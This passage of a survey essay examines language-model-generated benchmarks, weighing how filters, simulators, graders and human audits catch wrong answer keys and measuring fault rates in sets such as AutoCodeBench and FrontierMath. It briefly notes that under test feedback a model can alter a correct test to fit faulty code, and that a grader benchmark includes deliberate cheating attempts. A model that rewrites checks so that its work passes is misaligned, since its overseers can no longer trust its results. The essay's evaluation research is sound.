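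Material from people helped more. Ma and colleagues gave the model ten correct human solutions per problem, and failed attempts paired with the same person's later correction. On 270 recent problems, the resulting tests caught 91% of wrong solutions, compared with 81% for randomly generated tests. Even so, they caught every known wrong solution on only 33% of the problems, compared with 17% for the random tests.

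### Harder items, more wrong keys

BenchMaker's results show how hard it is to make items both difficult and correct. As the remedies for wrong keys raised the score for correct keys from 0.660 to 0.987, models' error rate on the hardest items fell from 55% to 43%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that wrong keys had made the items look harder than they were, since models lost marks for right answers. When BenchMaker then raised the error rate to 65%, the score for correct keys fell to 0.922.

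Its measure of difficulty may have contributed. If an easy item has a wrong answer key, the generator's answers will keep failing to match it, so the item looks extremely hard. Unless the later comparison corrects the key, that item can become an example for other items.

*Questioning the Questions* (2026) describes a similar problem in R-Zero, a method for training a model on its own questions. R-Zero has the model answer each question several times and keeps the question if between 30% and 80% of the answers agree with the most common one. This should remove questions that are too easy or too hard, but answers also vary when a question makes no sense.

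In R-Zero, the share of invalid questions grew over five rounds of training, and the filter made the problem worse. By the fifth round, only 28% of the questions the filter kept were valid, though the exact figure is uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol judged validity from samples. R-Zero produces training data, but a benchmark that selected items the same way would have the same problem.

The answers also got worse. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the answer keys R-Zero made for itself fell from 79% to 63% during training. In VisPlay, a similar system for questions about images, accuracy fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds as the model that wrote the questions became stronger.

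In *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to write problems that targeted its own weaknesses, then tested the same model on them. It had solved 77% of MATH, but it solved only nine of its own 20 problems (45%) on divisibility and related topics. With so few problems, the exact percentage means little.

Llama wrote more flawed problems in the areas where it was weakest, though Fu and colleagues don't report how many more. They removed the flawed problems, had three stronger models produce the answer keys, and checked the keys by hand.

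A set with many faulty items should also separate strong models from weak ones less well. Zheng, Luo and colleagues measured how closely success on each BenchBench item tracked success on the rest of the set. They found a correlation of −0.62 between this measure and the share of a generator's items that the filters removed. But their pooled results cover only six generators, and the correlation shrinks to about −0.15 without GPT-5 mini, which did best on both measures.

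A hard item can still have a reliable answer key if the answer can be found by an easier method than the one the test demands. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to generate programming contest problems, whose solutions must be fast as well as correct. Its system has a model write both an efficient solution and a brute-force one, which is simple but slow because it tries every possibility. The system keeps the problem only if the two solutions agree on all the tests that the brute-force program can finish.

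This check removed 27% of the problems and raised the share with a correct reference solution from 86% to 94%. About 4% of the problems were solvable, but the generator couldn't solve them when it took the test. The method needs a slow but simple solution, which many kinds of item lack. Both programs can also be based on the same misreading of the problem.

### What has improved since GPT-4

Newer models write better answer keys and tests. In *AutoCode*, 14% of the efficient solutions were wrong before the brute-force check, compared with 26% of GPT-4's LeetCode solutions, although the newer problems were probably harder. With GPT-5 writing the tests, *AutoCode*'s verdicts matched the official ones 98.7% of the time on 720 recent problems. With o3, an earlier OpenAI model, they matched 91.1% of the time on 7,538 older problems.

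The stronger model may not explain the whole difference. The 98.7% was measured on solutions written by models, and the 91.1% on solutions written by people. If model-written tests are best at catching model-like bugs, as Ma and colleagues found, GPT-5's task was easier. The tests by o3 also rejected 14% of the correct human solutions.

A model that is better at answering benchmark items isn't always better at writing them. Across the models in BenchBench, the two skills were only moderately related, with a rank correlation of 0.37. Filters removed 3.5% of the items written by GPT-5 mini and 14.1% of those written by Qwen3-Next-80B. The filters relied partly on models, so they could have missed mistakes that those models shared with the models writing the items.

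Models still repeat themselves, but less obviously. In its fifth round, R-Zero was rewording the same math question, and grouping by BLEU, a common measure of text overlap, put the copies in separate groups. Experts who reviewed *AutoCode*'s problems found that the models mostly combined known techniques. They judged that only 23% of the problems that passed the automatic check had novel or creative elements. Some tasks also still have unstated requirements. The grader for the 2026 software tasks failed agents for omitting details that the tasks never mentioned.

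Models have also been poor at judging whether a problem is worth asking. When Zhou and colleagues compared o3's ratings with those of expert contest programmers, the correlation was 0.07 for quality and 0.11 for novelty. The experts' quality ratings correlated with each other at 0.71, which suggests they shared a standard. But the ratings by o3 and GPT-4o correlated at 0.72, so checking one model against the other would have made their ratings look just as trustworthy. Stronger models may have become better judges since.

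## Can automatic checks take the reviewer's place?

One model's approval of another's item is weak evidence that the item is correct if the two make the same mistakes. An automatic check can give stronger evidence when the answer comes from a source such as a document, a calculation or a program's output, rather than from a model's opinion. Such checks are appealing because a system that needs no reviewer can build a test in minutes for a few dollars, on any subject with available documents or data, and replace it when it leaks.

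### Taking the answer from a document

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) starts from documents the user supplies. The system converts each document to plain text, splits it into passages and summarises it. Several language models then write questions and answers about each passage, using the summary for context. The models must also quote the words in the passage that support each answer.

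A program checks these quotations by finding the stretch of the passage that most resembles each one and scoring the similarity from 0 to 1. It drops the item unless the average score is above 0.85, which allows small slips but usually excludes invented quotations. The system then groups questions that mean nearly the same thing and keeps one from each group.

A program that compares the quotation with the passage can easily catch invented evidence, but it doesn't check the answer against the quotation. Suppose a sentence in the passage gives a city's population as 40,000 in 1950 and 90,000 in 2000, and the question is about 2000. A model could quote that sentence exactly, for a similarity of 1, and still put 40,000 in the answer key.

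Shashidhar and colleagues tested YourBench by rebuilding part of MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. For each of seven subjects, they gave it a few Wikipedia pages and got a new set of questions in under five minutes, for less than $2 and with no human review. Eight models answered both the original and the new questions. Ranked by average score across the seven subjects, the models were in the same order on both sets.

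This was partly luck. The averages printed for the new questions don't match the subject scores for six of the eight models. Averages recalculated from the subject scores do give identical rankings, but the models ranked second to fourth on the new questions are within 0.6 percentage points of each other. Each average has a standard error of about one point, so a different sample of questions could easily have changed their order.

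Shashidhar and colleagues also report a rank correlation of only 0.30 across the 56 combinations of model and subject, which mostly reflects changes in how hard each subject is. In international law, for instance, the two rankings differ only in the order of the models in fourth and fifth place. The score of Qwen2.5-72B, the best model overall, rose from 56% to 65% in virology and fell from 91% to 52% in social science.

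The social science scores are suspicious because six of the eight models scored between 83% and 92% on the original questions but between 48% and 53% on the new ones. Hard questions could produce this pattern, but so could many questions with wrong keys or no clear answer. The matching rankings don't show which explanation is right, because under Yuan and colleagues' formula, wrong keys that all models match equally often shrink the gaps between models without changing their order.

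A document can also help a generator write questions that it couldn't answer itself. In *AutoBencher*, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024) give the generator information that the tested models lack. For history, science and economics, the generator reads relevant Wikipedia articles. For other languages, it writes the question in English, where models tend to reason better, and a translation system translates it. For mathematics, it writes Python code and uses the result as the answer key, while the tested models must answer without running code.

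DSEval had been limited here because GPT-4's answer keys were right about as often as its answers. A generator that can read the article can write a correct key for a question it would have got wrong from memory. ChatGPT correctly answered more than 97% of the questions in an earlier benchmark that a model had written from memory, but only about 60% of AutoBencher's.

Li and colleagues automate the choice of topics too. The generator proposes several, writes a small set of questions on each, sees how well a model does and uses the results to propose harder topics. The system then looks for the topics with the highest value of:

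novelty + β<sub>1</sub> × difficulty + β<sub>2</sub> × separability

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model. Separability is the average distance between the models' scores and their mean. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' actual scores and the scores predicted from their results on older benchmarks. The weights β<sub>1</sub> and β<sub>2</sub> set how much difficulty and separability count. Users can also limit the search to topics they consider important, such as those whose Wikipedia pages get many views.

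With this search, Li and colleagues found that Gemini Pro, one of the strongest models on existing history tests, did worse than some much smaller models on the Permian extinction and on Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. This may be a real gap in its knowledge, but the search is also more likely to pick topics with faulty items. If 30% of the keys on a topic are wrong and the best model answers every question correctly, it scores 70%, and the topic gets a difficulty of 0.3 instead of 0. Wrong keys can also scramble the ranking, which raises novelty. Separability offsets this a little, because wrong keys usually bring the scores closer together. Still, a person should first read the items on the topics with the most surprising results.

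### Building hard problems from easy steps

*How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2025) describes CHASE, a method that produces a reliable answer key without having any model solve the finished problem. CHASE starts with a simple problem and a known answer, then adds steps. In one example, the first answer is that Jack has 4 pens. The generator adds that Jill has three times as many pens as Jack has now, and changes the question to how many Jill has. The new answer is 12. The combined problem doesn't state that Jack has 4 pens, so a model being tested has to work that out first. The generator can add more steps in the same way, starting from Jill's 12.

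After each addition, several different models solve the new step. If any model's answer differs from the generator's, the system discards the step and tries another. Each step is about as easy as the school problems these models already solve well, so matching answers are better evidence of correctness than they would be for the full problem. The full problem is still hard because each step is another chance to make a mistake. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, solves a ten-step problem only about 60% of the time.

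These checks can miss a fault in how the steps fit together. Suppose Jack starts with six pens and gives two away, and the second step is meant to triple the number he has now, but the generator leaves out the word "now". A model that checks only the second step starts from four pens, gets 12 and marks the step correct. Someone who reads the whole problem could reasonably start from six pens and get 18.

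Patel and colleagues use the same idea for questions about long documents. The generator first writes a question, such as how a student in New York can refuse a rent increase, and its answer. It then writes answers to similar questions, such as how to raise the rent on a flat that the student sublets, and then documents that contain both kinds of information. A second model compares each supposedly irrelevant point with the original question, and the system removes any point that would help to answer it. That comparison is much easier than finding the full answer in the documents.

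The best of 15 models scored about 40% to 60% on CHASE's three benchmarks in early 2025. Those scores are now out of date, but the generator can keep adding steps as models improve. However, a longer chain of simple arithmetic mainly tests whether a model can avoid slips, which is only one kind of difficulty.

### Running the code

For programming problems, a computer can run the answer key. In *InfoSynth*, Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write new Python problems by altering existing ones or combining several. The model also wrote a solution and tests for each problem, and the system ran them. If something failed, the system gave the model the output and its earlier attempts, and the model could change the solution, the tests or both. After three or five rounds, depending on the dataset, the system dropped the problems whose solutions still failed their tests.

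Garg and colleagues then hand-checked 100 problems from each of six datasets. Between 96% and 98% had correct solutions and tests consistent with the question, which is the basis for the reported figure of 97%. This is impressive for a 2024 model and much better than GPT-4's record on DSEval's LeetCode items.

However, the 97% applies only to problems that passed the filter. In one dataset based on LeetCode problems, GPT-4o generated 997 problems and the system kept 163, or 16%. (The paper labels the 163 as problems removed, but the models' scores fit a test with 163 items, not 834.) Across all six datasets, the system kept 36%.

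Throwing away most drafts is fine when they are easy to produce, but it changes what the benchmark covers. The filter was especially likely to remove problems with several interacting conditions. It also removed problems for which GPT-4o had written a correct solution but couldn't work out the exact numbers the tests should expect. The remaining problems tend to be short tasks that the generator could check.

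Passing the tests shows only that a solution agrees with them, and here the same model wrote both, so both can contain the same mistake. For example, in one generated problem that Garg and colleagues print, the task is to find the area of a rhombus from its diagonals and then use the side lengths to verify whether it is also a square. Every rhombus has four equal sides, so the side lengths alone can't show whether it is a square.

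A model that treats any four-sided shape with equal sides as a square could write code that only compares the sides. For a rhombus with diagonals of 6 and 8, whose sides are all 5, this code would return the correct area of 24 but wrongly report a square. If the model's test also expects a square, the code passes. An agent that compares the diagonals would then fail the test for correctly reporting that the shape isn't a square.

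More rounds of feedback wouldn't expose this error, because no test has failed. Feedback can also hide an error if the model changes a correct test to fit incorrect code. High test coverage doesn't rule it out either. InfoSynth's tests ran 99% or 100% of the lines in the solutions, but a line can run and still do the wrong thing. CHASE has a similar weakness in its programming problems, where the generator writes the tests after seeing its own solution.

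### Letting a simulator compute the answer

*Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called BeTaL. It requires a simulator, which is a program that generates the problems and computes the answer key. A language model only chooses the simulator's settings, such as the size of a board or the number of moves.

The aim is a benchmark of a given difficulty, such as one on which the tested model scores 50%. The designer model proposes settings, the simulator generates a small set of problems from them, and the tested model attempts the problems. If it scores 80%, the designer model receives the result and proposes settings that should be harder. After ten rounds, the system keeps the settings that brought the score closest to the target.

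In one task, a model must find operations that turn a starting number into a target number. To get from 3 to 36, it could double the number and then square it (3, 6, 36), or square it and then double it twice (3, 9, 18, 36). The grader carries out the proposed operations and checks the final number, so both solutions pass. DSEval's item on balancing the patient data had no such protection for alternative solutions.

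Dsouza and colleagues had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 design benchmarks on which o4-mini was meant to reach a target score, ranging from 25% to 90%. In three kinds of task, o4-mini's scores differed from the targets by an average of about 5 to 13 percentage points. With a search that varied the settings at random and reused the promising ones, the difference was 8 to 21 points. The size of the language models' advantage is uncertain because each experiment ran only three times and the margins of error are wide.

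With this method, the key can't contain a language model's mistakes, and the problems can be too hard for the designer to solve. But Dsouza and colleagues assume that the simulator is right. In another of their tasks, a board with pieces on it can turn anticlockwise. If the program turned the board clockwise by mistake, the key could be wrong for every item with a quarter turn. One bug can do more damage than many separate wrong keys, although a person only has to fix it once.

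A correct simulator can also produce items that test less than they should. In the arithmetic task, subtraction always takes the current number from itself, which gives 0. If a ten-step problem ends with a subtraction, the model can solve it with one subtraction at the start. Dsouza and colleagues mention that the task has several degenerate solutions. The task missed its target by the most when the aim was a hard benchmark.

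In BeTaL, people build the simulator and decide which settings it should have. Dsouza and colleagues tried to automate some of this by asking Claude Opus 4.1 to propose settings for a simulated airline's customer service, though a person still had to program the feasible ones. The new settings worked well for medium and hard benchmarks but missed the easier targets by up to 24 points, compared with up to 16 points for settings designed by people.

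### Giving another model the reviewer's job

Many questions have no source document, test or simulator that can settle the answer. For these, *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three models. Its benchmark, ATAD, has seven tasks about faults in short texts, such as finding the sentence that doesn't belong in a paragraph.

A teacher model writes an easy item. A validator checks that the item is complete, coherent and fair, and returns it with comments if it isn't. A student model then tries to solve it. If the student succeeds, the teacher writes a harder version and the validator checks that too. The item enters the benchmark when the student fails. If the teacher can't produce a valid harder version, the system keeps the last valid one.

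A student can fail because an item is hard or because the key is wrong, and only the validator stands between the second kind of item and the benchmark. To measure how much it helps, Yoa and colleagues had GPT-4o play all three roles, then generated another benchmark without the validator. Four models reviewed the items in both:

| Reviewing model | Items approved without validator | Items approved with validator |
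|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99% | 100% |

The increase for GPT-4o is weak evidence, since GPT-4o was also the validator. The increases for Claude and Llama are more convincing. But Gemini approved nearly every item in a set that GPT-4o mostly rejected, so an approval rate may depend as much on the reviewer as on the items. There are no human ratings to show which model was more accurate.

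The four models also scored 4 to 8 points higher on the benchmark made with the validator. Yoa and colleagues conclude that flawed items had made the other benchmark seem harder than it was. This is plausible and fits what happened with BenchMaker, but the validator may also have removed some good but difficult items.

The validator's instructions aren't very strict. They include the intended answer, which could make it easier to overlook a second answer. For the harder versions, they also tell the validator to "be lenient" and to accept minor imperfections.

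ATAD's scores suggest another fault, which checks on individual items would be unlikely to reveal. Guessing should score nearly 20% on the task of finding the off-topic sentence among five or six. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 6%, while most of the other models scored around 60%. It also did far worse than most models on the other tasks that require a sentence number, but not on the two with a list of options to choose from. The most likely cause is a mismatch in numbering. At least one printed answer key numbers sentences from zero, and a model that counts from one would be marked wrong even when it had found the right sentence.

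### Can models write the grader?

A numbering mismatch is a fault in the grader, or in the instructions about how to answer. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models write graders for agent tasks. For each of 222 tasks, the model receives the same instructions and environment as an agent doing the task, and writes a program that passes or fails any solution. Yin and colleagues then run these programs on a total of 4,993 solutions that the model hasn't seen, including unusual but correct ones and deliberate attempts to cheat.

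The main score is:

score = % of valid solutions accepted + % of invalid solutions rejected − 100

A grader that passes everything gets 0, as does one that fails everything. A perfect grader gets 100. These are some of the results for 19 models that used the same agent software:

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
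| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7% | 82.5% | 14.2 |

The best score with any software was 66.2, by Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code. All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. On average, the graders accepted 79% of valid solutions when the task was to call the right software functions, 40% when it was to change code, and 28% when it was to act in a simulated environment, such as a shop's customer service system.

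In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of the operations that an agent was allowed to use. The list left out a harmless query that only looks up a customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions used that query, so the grader failed all nine. In a retail task, the grader was supposed to count three office items but didn't include headphones as one of them, so it also rejected every valid solution.

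In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, graders that rejected every solution caused 88% to 96% of the wrongful rejections. The models in this experiment had no reference solution, but people who build benchmarks usually have one, and running the grader on it once would expose this fault.

A grader that accepts the reference solution but rejects other correct ones is harder to catch. In one software task, GPT-6 Astra's grader wrongly rejected changes to a kind of file that the task allowed solvers to edit. The model had tested the grader on a correct fix in another file, which passed, but never on a fix in that kind of file. Its tests therefore seemed to confirm that the grader worked. More reasoning didn't help much. A higher effort setting changed the model's score by +0.5 points in one set-up and −1.3 in another.

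The graders of established benchmarks have faults too. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and removed 45 because of confirmed defects in the original materials. Of those 45, 35 used a shared program that counted skipped tests as passed.

One of their checks is a good way to test a grader without reading all of it. They remove or change one of the grader's rules and run it again on a collection of correct and incorrect solutions. If no verdict changes, the collection doesn't test that rule, and a mistake in the rule could go unnoticed. Somebody still has to decide which solutions are correct and, when a label and the grader disagree, use the instructions to determine which is wrong.

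### What a correct key leaves open

When these methods work, they show that the answer key follows from the item, or from the document or program it is based on. A reviewer who approves an item also vouches that readers will understand the question as intended and that answering it takes the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Automatic checks provide much less evidence about these two points.

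The best evidence on clarity comes from YourBench. Twenty annotators assessed about 2,000 of its questions, with three people reading each one. They judged about 85% of the questions that had passed the filters to be clear, sensible and answerable from the source. The other 15% had also passed the quotation check. The criteria don't cover whether the answer key is correct, so the full fault rate could be higher.

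Choosing a better generator would help, though it can reduce variety. Shashidhar and colleagues found that 96% of o3-mini's questions were valid, the highest share of any model, but they were also the least varied. DeepSeek-V3 did well on both measures, with 90% valid questions and the second-highest score for variety.

Models can repair some unclear questions. One InfoSynth problem was to filter a list of usernames by the students' ages, but it didn't specify what to return if the list was empty. The system gave GPT-4o the question and its tests, and GPT-4o added the missing instruction. Rewriting questions this way raised most models' scores by 5% to 15%, so unclear questions had caused some of their earlier failures. But this only resolves ambiguities that the tests cover, and if a test is wrong, the rewritten question will match the error.

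CHASE has a more direct check for its programming problems. A second model gets the written task and the functions it needs, but not the solution, and writes its own code. The system then tests whether this code does the same thing as the original solution. This can expose a missing requirement, unless both models fill the gap in the same way. The check may also reject a clear problem that the second model can't solve.

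Checking whether an item tests the right ability is even harder, as one ATAD item shows. The task was to find the sentence that didn't fit a paragraph. The validator rightly rejected a draft about philosophy because all five sentences fitted. The teacher then wrote a paragraph on existentialism that falsely claimed Albert Camus based his idea of the absurd on quantum mechanics. This version had a clear answer, but a model could find it just by knowing something about Camus, without following how the sentences fit together. The validator approved it, even though its instructions included checking that each item suited its task.

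## How many items turn out to be faulty, and do people write better ones?

To estimate how many faulty items remain after automatic checks, people usually read a sample. Several teams that generated benchmarks with language models have done this, and in the two clearest cases the reviewers judged nearly nine items in ten valid. A fault rate above one in ten is high for a test that may have to separate models a few points apart, but later audits found even higher rates in two well-known benchmarks that people wrote or screened.

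### Two audits of programming problems

*AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes 3,920 programming problems, in 20 languages, that models produced without human help. DeepSeek-V3 took a piece of real code, turned it into a self-contained solution and wrote test inputs. Running the solution on these inputs produced the expected results. The model wrote the question last, from the solution and the tests. The tests therefore agree with the reference solution, but the question can easily leave something out because the model has already seen the solution.

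The problems then went through two filters. First, a weaker model tried each problem ten times, and the system dropped any that the model solved every time. DeepSeek-R1 then compared each remaining question with its tests, looking for mismatched names, results that varied at random and requirements missing from the question.

For the audit, six professional annotators marked problems in six of the languages as valid or invalid after seeing each question, its tests and a written review by DeepSeek-R1. They judged 87.6% valid, ranging from 83.5% in Python to 93.3% in Shell. Chou and colleagues don't report how many problems the annotators judged, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

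The true fault rate could well be higher than the remaining 12.4%. The annotators assumed that the question was right and only checked the tests against it. They also accepted tests that missed boundary cases, such as an empty list, so a problem with lax tests could count as valid. The annotators also saw a review by the same model that had already screened the benchmark, and it used much the same checklist both times. Annotators who relied on that review would have repeated some of its mistakes.

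The audit also left out the other 14 languages, which account for 2,787 problems, or 71% of the benchmark. The system made those problems by translating others from languages such as Python and Java, and translation can introduce new mistakes.

The most common fault was an incomplete question. Some tests called a function or class by a name that the question never gave, or expected a particular message for an unusual input. The generator was instructed to state every name that the tests use, and DeepSeek-R1's checklist covered the same point, but neither safeguard caught these cases. People can also make this mistake when they write a question with the solution at hand. Chou and colleagues noticed similar omissions in BigCodeBench, which people had annotated, but they don't say how often.

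*CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) started from the 196 Python problems in AutoCodeBench. GPT-4.1 combined code from different fields to make 1,308 new problems. It made another 551 by banning part of the known solution to an existing problem, such as a particular operator, so that a model would have to find another way. Three experts read 200 random problems of the first kind and 100 of the second, along with the tests and reference solutions, and judged 89.1% valid.

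That isn't a whole number of problems out of 300, so it is probably an average, perhaps of the three experts' separate ratings. If it is treated as a simple share of 300 problems, the 95% interval is:

0.891 ± 1.96 × √(0.891 × 0.109 ÷ 300) = 0.891 ± 0.035

The fault rate could therefore plausibly be between 7.4% and 14.4%, or about 140 to 270 faulty problems in a benchmark of 1,859.

A sample of this size can rule out a fault rate of 3% or 25%. It can't show that CreativeBench has a lower fault rate than AutoCodeBench, because their results differ by only 1.5 percentage points. To reliably detect a difference that small between two ways of generating problems, auditors would need about 7,000 problems from each, more than either team published.

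The interval also accounts only for chance in which problems were sampled. If the experts missed a third of the faulty problems, the real fault rate would be about 16%, which is outside the interval. Reading more problems in the same way would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct for the faulty problems the experts missed.

Whether a response passes depends on a judging model as well as the tests, because tests that compare outputs can't detect whether a solution used a banned operator. The experts checked that the tests were correct and matched the question, which gives little evidence of how reliable the judging model is.

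Faults in one benchmark can also pass into the next. Python had the lowest validity of the six languages in AutoCodeBench, at 83.5%. At that rate, about 32 of the 196 starting problems would be faulty. Each starting problem led to nearly three problems with banned parts on average, so one bad set of tests could reappear in several items.

Both results are worse than the 97% for InfoSynth's short Python problems, but that system had discarded most of its drafts.

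### An audit of labels and a contest of questions

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), by an independent researcher, tests whether models know what they are good at and act on that knowledge. It reports an error rate of 0.24%, but this figure is not the share of faulty items. Three models, including GPT-4o, wrote the benchmark's 5,000 multiple-choice questions, and the system kept a question if at least two of three checking models chose the same answer. The benchmark also has 597 longer tasks, each combining two skills.

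The author labelled 420 cases by hand without seeing the automatic labels, then compared the two. They disagreed in 42 cases. In 40 of these, a program had failed to extract the answer correctly from a model's reply. One of the other two was ambiguous, and in the last the automatic label was simply wrong, which gives 1 in 420, or 0.24%. (The published agreement rates imply a 43rd disagreement with no stated cause.)

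Parsing errors and wrong labels have different remedies, so it is reasonable to separate them. But a program that misreads replies still grades incorrectly. Counting every disagreement in the same audit raises the error rate from 0.24% to 10%.

Of the 40 parsing errors, 35 came from one experiment, in which models had to notice false premises. The program misread about one case in six there. Some models detected every false premise and one detected none, and Wang concludes that these extreme scores reflect real behaviour. That may be right if the errors were spread evenly over the models, but errors concentrated in one model could explain most of its score.

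The audit also provides little evidence about the questions themselves. Only 50 of the 420 cases came from the experiment that used the 5,000 questions. One of those 50 had the audit's only wrong label, which is compatible with a true error rate of about 0.1% to 11%. Another 50 came from the experiment with the longer tasks. The author found no wrong labels among them, which is compatible with a rate of up to 7%. According to the documentation, several models were meant to check the answers to these tasks, but the check was not finished in time, so some answer keys may be wrong.

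In a separate check, five people labelled the same 600 cases. Each pair agreed on 90% to 96% of them, and all five agreed on 85.5%. If people disagree this much about whether a problem is valid, a fault rate of 11% or 12% depends noticeably on who the reviewers are, and two careful reviewers could reach different figures for AutoCodeBench.

In *GAPS*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) compare generated questions with human-written ones. Their system writes clinical questions from a guideline on lung cancer. Some ask for a fact, such as when to repeat a scan of a small growth in the lung. Others go beyond the guideline, such as how to manage one of these growths during pregnancy. Shown one question of each kind, generated and human-written, clinicians chose the one that better represented the idea being tested. They preferred more than half of the generated questions, even though ties counted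 against the generated questions.

This is good evidence that a model can write a relevant, natural question when it has a reliable document to work from. But the clinicians compared only the questions, and most of the material that decides a score is in the answer key. An AI agent wrote the marking criteria, which average about 18 for each of the 92 published questions. A well-written question about a drug dose could win the comparison even if its criteria contained the wrong dose.

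The system also kept only the questions that passed this comparison and a difficulty check. Chen and colleagues describe the process as fully automated, but the clinicians were in effect choosing which questions to publish. The result supports using a model to draft questions and a person to select them, but not using the model alone.

### How FrontierMath went from 7% to 42%

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, so its error rate should show what careful human work can achieve. When Epoch AI released the benchmark, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) defines an error as a fatal ambiguity in the question, or a mistake in the answer key or the grading program. By October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but assumed 10% to be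 safe.

Epoch AI used that 10% to estimate how many problems were still too hard for models. Across 127 runs of various models, 57% of the problems in the main set had been solved at least once. Epoch AI guessed that further runs would raise this to 70% at most. It attributed 10 points of the remaining 30% to errors, which left 20% of the benchmark that was probably too hard for models.

Issues with FrontierMath began to appear as newer models solved more of its problems. While testing GPT-5.2, Epoch AI found issues with two problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that two versions of GPT-5.2 should have received credit for both problems, and that three other models or versions should have received credit for one of them. Epoch AI fixed the problems and updated the scores.

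On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of these flags were right, but waited for a thorough human review before publishing new scores. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gave the result:

| Part of the benchmark | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
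|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The hardest problems, those in Tier 4, didn't have errors more often than the rest, though with only 50 of them a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed. The faulty ones seem to have been harder to repair. Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, but only 5 of the 128 in the other tiers.

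The rise from 7% to 42% probably happened because the early checks missed most of the errors and better models made them easier to find. Reviewers can look for wrong keys where several strong models agree on a different answer, but this doesn't work if the models can't solve the problem. A looser definition of an error can't account for most of the rise, since the original estimate was about fatal ambiguities and faulty keys or graders, and the May notice also described the errors as fatal.

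The human review still mattered. A third of 350 is about 117, and the final count was 147, so about 30 more problems turned up between the notice and the update. People may have added more than that, because some of the original flags were probably mistaken.

After the update, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that all scores were higher but the rankings were similar. Claude Fable 5 ranked first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 50% and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro on the old version. Comparing these scores doesn't measure the effect of the corrections, because both the model and the problems changed.

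Judging by the counts, the effect could have been large. If the right answer had been marked wrong on every faulty problem in Tiers 1–3, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 57% on the old version. The real limit was probably higher, since a solver can sometimes guess what an ambiguous question means. But a score of 50% is much more impressive if the highest possible score is 57%, or even 75%, than if it is 100%.

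The October estimate of how many problems were beyond models also no longer holds. If 42% of the problems had errors instead of 10%, the same subtraction gives a negative number. Some of the faulty problems must have been among the 57% that models had solved, so the calculation can't be repeated exactly. Still, many of the problems that looked too hard for models in 2025 were probably just faulty.

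Other expert-written tests have had similar problems. In a 2026 revision of Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of difficult academic questions, more questions needed changes than passed unchanged.

### Faults collect among the hardest items

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a problem in real software. People wrote the original reports and code, and OpenAI had software developers screen the tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. In February 2026, OpenAI reported material flaws in 82 (59.4%) of the 138 tasks it had audited.

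However, OpenAI had chosen those 138 tasks for their difficulty, so the rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If all the other tasks were sound, the overall fault rate would be 82 in 500, or 16.4%. The actual rate is probably higher, since some of the other tasks are likely to be faulty too, but it could still be far below 59.4%.

A made-up example shows how a much lower rate could produce this result. Suppose 100 of the 500 tasks are faulty, and a strong model solves 85% of the sound tasks but only 15% of the faulty ones. It fails on 60 sound tasks and 85 faulty ones. An auditor who reads only these 145 tasks will find that 59% are faulty, although only 20% of the whole benchmark is.

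Selecting for difficulty when building a benchmark can concentrate faults, as with R-Zero's filter. AutoCodeBench's first filter removed the problems that a weaker model solved in all ten attempts, which were about a quarter of the Python problems. It would almost never have removed a problem whose tests reject correct solutions. If all the removed problems were sound, the filter raised the fault rate of the remaining Python problems by about a third. The second filter would have lowered the rate again, but only by removing problems with the kinds of fault that DeepSeek-R1 could recognise.

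The effect is still visible in the finished benchmark. In the six audited languages, about 33% of the problems went unsolved by every model that Chou and colleagues tested, and the annotators judged about 12% of the problems invalid. If all the invalid problems were among the unsolved ones, more than a third of the unsolved problems would be invalid. Chou and colleagues correctly point out that at least 20% of the benchmark would still be valid problems that no model solved. But someone who studied only the unsolved problems to learn what models can't do would be using a much less reliable set than the benchmark as a whole.

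Human-written benchmarks run the same risk when their makers keep only the questions that current models get wrong.

### The audits side by side

| Benchmark | Who wrote the items | What the reviewers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeBench | Models | Whether tests match the question, in 6 of 20 languages | 12.4% faulty |
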